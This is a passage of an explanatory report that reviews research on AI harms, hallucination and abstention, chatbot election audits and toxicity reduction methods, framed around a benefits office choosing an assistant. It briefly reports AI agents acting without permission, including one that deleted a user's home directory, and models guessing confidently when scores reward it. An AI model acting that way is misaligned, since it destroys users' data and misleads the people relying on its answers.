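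To build a taxonomy from the posts, the model extracted short descriptions such as "API token leaks" and merged similar ones in batches of 200. It then arranged the 20,000 most common descriptions into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without being given an existing list to follow. The model then assigned each post to one or more categories. General frustration came up in 45 percent of posts, errors and fabrications in 16 percent, and psychological distress in 14 percent.

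The researchers compared their taxonomy with an expert one from MIT that has 24 categories. Theirs fully covered 13 categories, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. It also contained harms that the experts' list lacked, such as unfair pay algorithms for delivery drivers. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Complaints about AI agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

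The method's main advantage is speed, since posts about a product change appeared within days. Its counts are less reliable. When two researchers checked 50 posts that the filter had accepted, only 70 percent were about harm from AI. The paper also reports that the filter caught 97 percent of relevant posts, but that figure comes from a sample in which the filter had accepted half the posts. The reported scores imply that one of the 50 rejected posts they checked was relevant. If that rate held for the roughly five million rejected posts, the filter would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught closer to 80 percent of them overall. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single post.

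The sample is also skewed, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers left out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words, and they did not systematically test the method in other languages. They chose the communities by how much people there discussed AI harms in May and June 2026, at the end of the period. That may exaggerate the growth over time, because communities where complaints had recently increased were more likely to be selected.

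None of the 47 subcategories is specifically about public benefits, but claimants who have trouble with AI may not write about it on Reddit. Rowe and colleagues present their method as a way to decide what to investigate and suggest running it on other material, such as support tickets. The benefits office could apply it to the problems claimants report through its own page.

### Cost, representation and power

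Critics of participatory work most often object that it is slow and expensive. Rowe and colleagues, who are sympathetic to it, accept that it can't keep pace with new product releases. But claimants' lives change more slowly than models do, so what the office learns about irregular shifts or shared phones will still be useful after the next upgrade, when it would have to repeat its tests of the model. Leaving people out isn't always cheaper, either. A few sessions with tenants who use housing vouchers might have exposed the false answers of New York City's chatbot before its launch.

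Another worry is that the people who take part aren't typical. Even a randomly chosen group can miss rare problems if it is small. Twelve random claimants would have a 72 percent chance of including someone with a problem that affects one claimant in ten, but only an 11 percent chance if it affects one in a hundred. The usual reply is that a workshop is for discovering kinds of harm, and that measuring how common they are comes later, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats twelve opinions as a survey. The office can also seek out the people with the most to lose, for example through food banks and legal aid clinics, instead of waiting for volunteers.

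A harder objection to answer is that people may be consulted without being given any power. An office can listen to claimants and launch the product unchanged, much as the team that Nahar and colleagues observed filled in its templates after the work was done. The consultation may even make things worse, because the office can now cite it as proof of care. Supporters would give participants some control, such as a right to delay the launch, and would have the office publish what participants asked for and what it did in response. An office has little reason to accept such limits voluntarily, which is one argument for a legal duty to assess impact.

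Finally, a builder choosing between two models can compare their benchmark scores, even if it is unclear what those scores measure, but it is harder to compare what people said in workshops about each product. Shared categories like those of Solaiman and colleagues help, but they lose some local detail. The office could also turn what it hears into tests. If claimants keep confusing calendar days with working days, it can write 50 questions about deadlines and ask them of every model it considers. The tests would show which model makes the fewest deadline errors, but reducing those errors further would still require better training or safeguards.

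## Can factual errors be trained away?

The office's 50 questions about deadlines would count two kinds of mistake together. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues' distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from a source or instruction the model received. An answer can contain one kind of error without the other. Suppose the manual gives claimants 10 days to report extra income, but the state has since changed the limit to 15. An assistant that answers "10 days" is faithful to the manual but wrong about the law. If it answers "15 days" from memory, it is right about the law, but a groundedness checker would flag the answer for departing from the manual.

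The office can fix the first answer by updating the manual, and training the model could not have helped. Training matters more when the model has no source, or has one that doesn't contain the answer. It then has to recall the fact, guess, or say that it can't answer.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a pretrained model would make false statements even if every sentence in its training data were true, so the many false statements on the web can't be the only cause. Some errors arise because certain facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but if its training data never mention a person's birthday, it can't work out the date from text about other people.

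The proof links writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them. Take a pile of statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training data, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile if we accept each statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods, and reject the rest. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then:

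error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the share of the model's output that is false. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is zero when statements above the cutoff make up the same share of the model's output as they do of the true text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

The sorter can fail in two ways. If it accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice its share of the pile, so the model will write it fairly often. If it rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model must give the missing probability to other statements below the cutoff, and most of it goes to falsehoods because few of those statements are true.

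Suppose users ask about 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and the training data contained 800 of them. The model gives the right date for those 800 and spreads its guesses for the other 200 evenly over 365 days. Each question has 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each guessed date has a probability of 1/365, which is below the cutoff, so the sorter rejects every date for the 200 unknown people. The true dates it wrongly rejects make up 10 percent of the pile, and doubling that gives 20 percent. Each question has two valid responses, the date and "I don't know", so the correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. Subtracting it gives a lower bound of about 19.5 percent on the error rate, and the model gets 19.9 percent of the questions wrong.

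Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a dataset is missing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, there is roughly a 20 percent chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to facts. They show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on facts that follow no pattern is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The model may remember the facts it saw once, but their share indicates how many others it never saw.

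In full, with *s* for the share seen once and *N* for the number of training examples, the result holds with at least 99 percent probability and reads:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The third term is substantial for small datasets, subtracting about 12 points when *N* is a million and 1.5 when *N* is 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a training procedure whose error rate comes close to this floor on large datasets, so no proof could raise the floor by much for datasets of that size.

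The proof assumes error-free training data, users who ask the same mix of questions that the data contain, and a single way to write each fact. It also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but income limits may not, because if a limit rises by a fixed amount for each household member, a model could work out a limit missing from its training data. Relaxing the other assumptions would generally add errors.

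Facts that appear only once in the training data are only one cause of error. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, as the theory predicts, since capitals appear often in the data. But titles of books and articles usually appear several times too, and models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent such facts poorly. Their extreme example is an old kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of", which should end with "her mind", from the same sentence starting with "He", which should end with "his mind". Across such pairs it errs at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

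### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, reaches its conclusion only for calibrated models. If the model in the birthday example said "I don't know" about the 200 people it had never read about, it would make no errors. But it would then say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training data, so δ would rise to 20 percent and the bound would fall to slightly below zero. The result therefore applies to a model that has only had pretraining. Post-training can get around it by making the model more cautious than the text it learned from.

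OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. It also argues that better accuracy will not eliminate them, because some questions cannot be answered. Even a small model can recognise its limits. One that has no Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model that has a little must assess whether it has enough to answer.

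Removing every false sentence from the training data would not remove the floor, and neither would adding examples of people admitting ignorance, since the proof allows for those. An assistant could avoid misleading anyone by always saying "I don't know", but then it would never help anyone. Abstention should therefore be judged by how many correct answers a model gives up for each wrong one it avoids.

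### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Makers already have several methods that reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists partly because makers choose between models using benchmarks that count only correct answers. On such a benchmark, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one could rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

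A model can score higher on accuracy than another while giving far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. The company's later GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly but only 20.8 percent wrongly, because it declined to answer most of the rest. When the researchers told both models to guess and that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8 percent and o4-mini 20.2 percent, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from its readiness to guess.

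An old remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and abstaining earns 0, answering with confidence *p* has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). That is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table shows the result for a model that is 60 percent sure.

| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
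|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. The same model can then guess in a quiz and decline to answer when a mistake would be harmful. They concede that real users rarely state a penalty. This is less of a problem for a builder such as the office, which could state one in the instructions that accompany every message. The office would still have to check that the model responds sensibly.

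### Checking whether repeated answers agree

Asking a model the same question more than once can show whether it is guessing, because it should give the same answer each time if it has learned the fact well. When OpenAI asked a popular chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues tested this idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program kept the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The error rates below follow from the reported accuracy and net scores.

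| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check cut errors by a third to two-thirds, which is a lot for something so simple. With it, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 7 fewer correct ones. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check improved every model's score.

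The researchers then repeated the test with the penalty stated in the question, and the check helped at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, however, they used a different version that picks the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have done better by never answering, even though the question stated the penalty. Developers therefore can't count on a stated penalty to make a model careful enough.

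The check also takes extra time and money, since each question needs two answers and a comparison. It catches an error only when the two answers differ. If the training data repeat last year's income limit on thousands of pages, a model may give that limit both times.

### How current models compare

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark that takes abstention into account. Its 6,000 original questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The benchmark reports three measures:

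- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which include partial answers and abstentions.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives results for an updated set of questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21 percent correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, must be about 57 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent.

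The rankings differ because the hallucination rate excludes correct answers. Fable gives few wrong answers overall, but when it doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a rate of 4 percent, nearly always declines to answer in such cases. Even if it got no questions right, it would give only about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third at 8 percent, which fits OpenAI's point that a model with little knowledge can still recognise its limits.

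The right model for a builder depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini 4 Carbon answers half the questions correctly. It would then get 2 percent wrong, for a net score of 48 against Fable's 67. That score subtracts 1 point for each percent wrong. If it subtracted 3, Fable would score 79 − 36 = 43 and the Gemini model 50 − 6 = 44. If a benefits office thinks a wrong deadline does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good, it might prefer the more cautious model and pass the unanswered questions to caseworkers.

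Scores have risen very quickly since the benchmark began. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36 percent. Those figures imply that it answered about 31 percent of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate near 49 percent. Fable's share of wrong answers is well under half as large, but its hallucination rate is slightly higher. The comparison is rough because the new version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy. Still, it suggests that most of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly, and little from declining more often to answer the rest.

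### When the model can look things up

Retrieval is the usual remedy for missing knowledge. It helps most with facts that are rare in the training data or have changed since training, because the model no longer has to remember them. Jackson and colleagues point out that the model's own knowledge still matters, since a model has to understand a question and its acronyms to search well. With retrieval, the model also has to decide what to do when the search returns the wrong page.

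Models often get that decision wrong. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The first contained questions with no definite answer, the second paired questions with passages that didn't contain the answer, and the third left out a document needed for the answer. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. In a benefits office, this might happen when a search returns the page on housing aid for a question about food aid, and the assistant answers anyway.

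The wording of a question can make errors more likely. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. Six open models gave a substantive reply to 16.2 percent of questions about whether such a thing existed, but to 33.4 percent of questions about what it meant, which assume that it exists. A claimant who asks where to send a form that doesn't exist is making the same assumption.

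The six models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3. Jung and Gonen count every reply that isn't an abstention as a hallucination, so some of the counted replies may have been sensible attempts to interpret an odd phrase. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate may partly reflect general caution.

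*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* found an even wider range when it tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe, explicitly allowing "NA" as an answer. Depending on the model, they described the invented species 0.5 to 92 percent of the time. The small model gpt-5-nano did best, slightly better than the full GPT-5.

### Training to abstain

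If scores that ignore abstention encourage guessing, a developer could train the model on scores that account for it. Terven and colleagues compared this with leaving the model unchanged and training a separate checker to decide whether to show its answer. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model, and 2,000 test questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA. Each method had to answer only when its confidence exceeded a threshold of 65 or 85 percent. The table combines the results for the two thresholds.

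| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Four versions of reinforcement learning | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% |
| Filter based on the original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The filter prompts the original model with the question of whether its answer is true, then adjusts the resulting probability to match how often such answers were right on a separate set of questions. The checker is a copy of the model trained further on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong. It answered more questions than the filter, with a lower error rate. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the filter let through only two of the 2,000. At the lower threshold, the two methods answered about equally often, but the checker had an error rate of 16.2 percent, compared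 with 23.0 percent for the filter.

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but no version had a better average score than the simple filter. The differences between versions also changed direction from one training run to another. Terven and colleagues suggest a possible reason. The training program compares each sampled response with the others for the same question. If every response attempts an answer, a higher penalty for mistakes lowers every reward by the same amount in this scoring scheme, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can learn the value of abstaining only when some of its samples abstain. They don't conclude that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention, and they used only about 24 hours of computing for all twelve runs.

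The checker was less successful on a second set of questions, NQ-Open. It answered 9.5 percent of them, and 43.0 percent of those answers were wrong. It still beat the filter on average, but never answering would have scored higher. The grading program accepted only responses that matched a listed answer. In a partial review of 150 responses, 40 that the program had marked wrong were correct. Correcting those labels left the checker's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged and still didn't show that it was worth using on NQ-Open.

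This kind of checker reads only the question and the proposed answer, so a builder could in principle add one to a model whose weights it can't change. The poor transfer to NQ-Open suggests that the office should train and calibrate the checker on benefits questions, with answers marked by caseworkers. A checker trained on quiz questions might be badly overconfident about deadlines.

### Reading uncertainty inside the model

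Nguyen and colleagues looked for evidence of doubt before a model writes its first word, when it has a score for every possible next token. They took the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know" and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of this difference matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

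Each internal part of a model raises or lowers this margin. To find the parts that matter, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one. They first set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them all. The parts whose gates resisted were the important ones, about 5 percent of the parts in a typical model.

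The parts that favour answering tended to act earlier than the parts that favour abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result. Greatly strengthening the parts that favour answering could almost eliminate mistaken abstentions, but strengthening those that favour abstaining, even a thousandfold, never eliminated unsupported answers. Models may therefore answer unanswerable questions even though they contain some signal that they shouldn't.

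A small classifier that uses these internal contributions was better than the models at deciding when to answer and when to abstain. Across the ten models, the share of correct decisions rose by 12.2 points, from about 69 to 81 percent, and mistaken abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent of answerable questions. The gain was 6.9 points on two sets of questions that were not in its training data. The circuit may not explain all of the improvement, because an earlier method that uses other internal activity reached about 79 percent on the same main tests.

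This method detects only unanswerable questions, so it misses wrong answers to answerable ones, such as an outdated income limit. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a builder who rents a commercial model normally doesn't have. But the model's maker could run such a classifier and pass a warning to the builder's product, which could then send the question to a caseworker.

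### What audits of deployed chatbots found

Benchmarks mostly use short questions with settled answers. Auditors ask chatbots what the public asks, and their results are more mixed. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, describes asking leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the answers to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

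Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. A benefits assistant could easily make the same mistake with a rule that varies from state to state. Asking the questions daily was useful because a chatbot that answered correctly on Monday might have been wrong on Sunday, and an auditor who asked only once would miss the error.

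The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online harms, tested how six developers' default models answer questions about American elections (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). The 2,400 prompts covered ten states, with 15 ordinary questions about how to vote and five about disputed claims for each state, all asked in English and Spanish. The models often gave outdated, unclear or inaccurate answers and did notably worse in Spanish. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, also reports a significant gap between the two languages.

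Other audits differ widely on how common errors are. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), a study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections. CyberScoop reports lower and falling error rates in tests by the nonprofit States United. In 2025, 6.9 percent of answers from Google's AI and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's contained verifiable errors, such as the wrong candidates or bad directions to polling places. In follow-up tests in three states in 2026, neither made any. States United's *AI and Elections* nevertheless calls the answers incomplete and inconsistent.

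The audits probably don't contradict one another. They used different questions and chatbots, and a long answer about a political dispute can contain more errors than a short one about a polling station. An office that wants to know its own error rate has to repeatedly grade answers to its own claimants' questions rather than rely on a rate from any of these audits.

Users have trouble spotting these errors because false answers read as smoothly as true ones. The theory of Kalai and colleagues helps explain why. Grammar and spelling follow patterns, so pretraining makes a model good at both long before it has learned every rare fact. Clumsy wording in older software might have put a reader on guard, but a modern chatbot will state an invented deadline in perfect English. In an NBC News interview quoted by ISD, Max Read, who co-wrote the election audit, said that chatbots present information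 "in an overconfident way that sometimes misrepresents the information".

Most of the remedies above are also least likely to catch errors that come from outdated rules or rules from the wrong place. A model trained on thousands of mentions of an old income limit will probably give that limit with high confidence. Its repeated answers will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error, and training it to abstain when uncertain won't help. The office would do better to attach a date and a place to every page of its manual, have the assistant ask which state the claimant lives in, and show the date of the rule next to the answer.

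## Is toxic text better filtered out or learned and suppressed?

Learning more facts generally helps a model avoid factual errors, but it is less clear whether learning more insults makes it ruder. Some researchers would remove toxic text from the training data so the model never learns to write it. Others would leave some in and later suppress the model's tendency to produce such text, because a model that has seen little abuse may not recognise it. The benefits office's assistant, for example, should never insult a claimant, but it has to understand a threatening message that a claimant pastes in.

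### How toxicity became measurable

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) gave researchers a common test of how readily models produce toxic text. The team took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and had models continue the first half, called the prompt. Perspective API, a Google classifier whose scores have shifted over the years, rated each text from 0 to 1 for the probability that it was toxic. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so the team drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic themselves.

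Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each. Gehman and colleagues reported two measures:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the worst of the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Toxicity probability is much higher than the chance that a single continuation is toxic. If each continuation has a 2 percent chance of being toxic, the chance that all 25 are clean is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 percent, so about 40 percent of prompts yield at least one toxic continuation. The same model would score 18 percent with 10 continuations per prompt and 87 percent with 100, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same number of continuations.

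GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48 percent on non-toxic prompts and 88 percent on toxic ones. GPT-3, with about 1,500 times as many parameters, scored 50 and 87 percent. If every non-toxic prompt were equally risky, GPT-2's 48 percent would mean that about 2.6 percent of its continuations were toxic, but the risk varies a lot, so the true average is higher. For 327 prompts, every model in the study wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9, including those the researchers had tried to detoxify. Many of these prompts were toxic, but some were innocent fragments that ended in words like "full of".

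### Early remedies and what they cost

Gehman and colleagues also tried several remedies on GPT-2. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 48 to 43 percent. Further training on non-toxic web pages lowered it to 23 percent. A method called PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it generates text, lowered it to 17 percent, the lowest in the study. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. If every prompt were equally risky, 17 percent with 10 continuations would be about 37 percent with 25, so further training may have been the better remedy.

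These methods also did harm that the toxicity scores didn't measure. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, detoxified a version of GPT-2 in four ways and checked how well it still handled harmless tweets. For most of the methods they used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and at the strongest setting of a method called GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. Human raters also found that the detoxified models tended to change the subject when a prompt was in African American English.

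Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. People who don't know African American English often mark it as toxic. Much online abuse targets minorities, so the names of these groups also appear disproportionately in comments labelled toxic. A method that steers away from such comments therefore also steers away from the dialect and the names.

Those results are five years old and concern a small model. Newer experiments mostly report averages over all prompts, which would hide such a harm, so they don't show whether it has gone away. A benefits office could look for it by sending its assistant the same enquiry in several dialects and comparing the answers.

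### How DExperts changes the next word

Some methods leave the model's weights alone and change its choice of words as it writes. DExperts, from 2021, runs three models side by side: the base model, a copy trained further on non-toxic comments, and a copy trained further on toxic ones. At each step, all three give every possible next token a score. The program combines them:

adjusted score = base score + α × (non-toxic model's score − toxic model's score)

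The number α sets the strength of the steering. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (non-toxic probability ÷ toxic probability)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is a complete", only two words can follow, and α is 1.5. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this.

| Next word | Base model | Non-toxic model | Toxic model | Before rescaling | Final probability |
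|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 60% | 20% | 80% | 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075 | 2% |
| stranger | 40% | 80% | 20% | 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 | 98% |

Where the two copies agree, their scores cancel out and the base model's scores are unchanged, so the method can remove insults without damaging the grammar. The method also depends on a model that has learned to be abusive, because it uses the toxic copy's scores to identify what to avoid.

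Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the method on the smallest GPT-2. DExperts reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2 percent to zero on a subset of RealToxicityPrompts. On prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that demean minorities without using slurs, 1.5 percent of continuations were toxic.

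That 1.5 percent is hard to interpret because the study gives no score for unmodified GPT-2 on the same prompts. Surana and colleagues also generated only one continuation per prompt. If each continuation had a 1.5 percent chance of being toxic, generating 25 per prompt would produce at least one toxic continuation for about 31 percent of prompts.

Running three models raised the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2 seconds. On ToxiGen it took 3.2 seconds, which the researchers take to mean that the method struggles with subtle hate speech. A simpler explanation is that they let the model write 30 tokens there instead of 20, which would take about 3 seconds at the same speed.

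DExperts did far worse in a comparison in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), which used a larger GPT-2 and 1,199 especially provocative prompts, with three continuations each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell only from 64 to 56 percent. Part of the reason may be that Saglam and Kalogerias set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, close to zero. The model then nearly always picks the highest-scoring word, so an adjustment has little effect unless it changes which word scores highest. They give this explanation for the failure of a related method.

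The comparison also included RAD, which uses a separate reward model to score candidate words. At its strongest setting, RAD reduced the share to 5 percent, but perplexity rose from 4.1 to 7.2. The paper's own method reduced the share to 0.3 percent by repeatedly adjusting the numerical form of the prompt until Perspective API scored the reply below 0.5. Perspective API also graded the results, which helps explain the low figure, but the method still did well with a different grader.

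### What cleaning the data achieves

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to remove toxicity from the dataset by rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it. A language model rephrases each hateful sentence, while a small model trained on hate speech helps it avoid toxic words. They generate several versions and keep the one that best combines low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning.

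The researchers then trained four existing models further on the rewritten text. GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 54 to 18 percent, and Llama 2 7B's from 59 to 16 percent. (The 42 percent starting point given for GPT2-XL in the paper's abstract is the score of the best earlier methods, not of the unmodified model.) The models' writing became more repetitive, and Llama 2's perplexity more than doubled, but its score on a broad exam fell by only about two points.

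All four models had already been pretrained on ordinary text, which presumably included plenty of abuse. The experiment therefore shows that further training on clean text can suppress what a model has learned. Opponents of heavy filtering recommend this approach, so the result is weaker support for filtering than it seems.

In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test by training models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. In one version, they substituted clean text for every passage that scored above 0.25 for toxicity. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model.

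| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 18.7 |
| Removing texts with banned words | 45% | 18.5 |
| Removing texts with high toxicity scores | 36% | 18.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) on the unfiltered model | 43% | 19.1 |
| RAD on the unfiltered model | 14% | not reported |
| Penalty for predicting toxic tokens (IF-Guide) | 6.5% | 22.2 |

The toxicity filter cut the rate of toxic output by 40 percent without raising perplexity, and it did better than DPO, a common way of training a model on people's preferences. But more than a third of prompts still produced toxic output, even though the researchers used the same classifier to filter the data and to grade the output.

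IF-Guide keeps the toxic text and reverses what the model learns from it. Coalson and colleagues first estimate how much each token in the training data would push the model towards known toxic continuations and away from harmless ones. They select up to 2 percent of all tokens, and IF-Guide penalises the model for giving those tokens a high probability:

loss = −(sum of ln *p* over ordinary tokens) + λ × (sum of ln *p* over toxic tokens)

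Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, and λ, set to 1, is the strength of the penalty. Perplexity rose by almost a fifth. Applying the same penalty during later training instead reduced toxicity by a similar amount and barely reduced fluency.

The resulting model had probably learned to recognize toxic text and avoid producing it. The researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless prompts, and reversing that pattern made the model produce toxic text for essentially every prompt.

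*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) adds some support for deleting toxic text, although it measured bias and not toxic output. About 3.4 percent of the sentences in its small training set were toxic or hateful. Deleting them reduced bias significantly, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences had a smaller effect. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences did little to reduce bias, possibly because that model introduced its own biases.

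### What a model gains from toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for keeping toxic text. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of C4, the filtered web dataset. They also trained versions from scratch on the same C4 text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They increased the 4chan share in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 25 percent.

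Li and colleagues start from the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction in its internal activity. A model has more concepts than room for separate directions, so some overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and that of any other concept (the absolute cosine similarity, from 0 to 1). If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, informal speech, suppressing toxicity will also damage informal speech. In a toy model, a rare kind of data became less entangled as they added more of it.

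To see whether this held in Olmo, they trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the model. Average accuracy was only about one point higher in the model trained with 4chan data. However, that model had more heads whose classifiers were highly accurate. Those heads matter most for steering, which shifts the activity of the 30 best heads away from toxicity as the model generates text.

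The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10 percent 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
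| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
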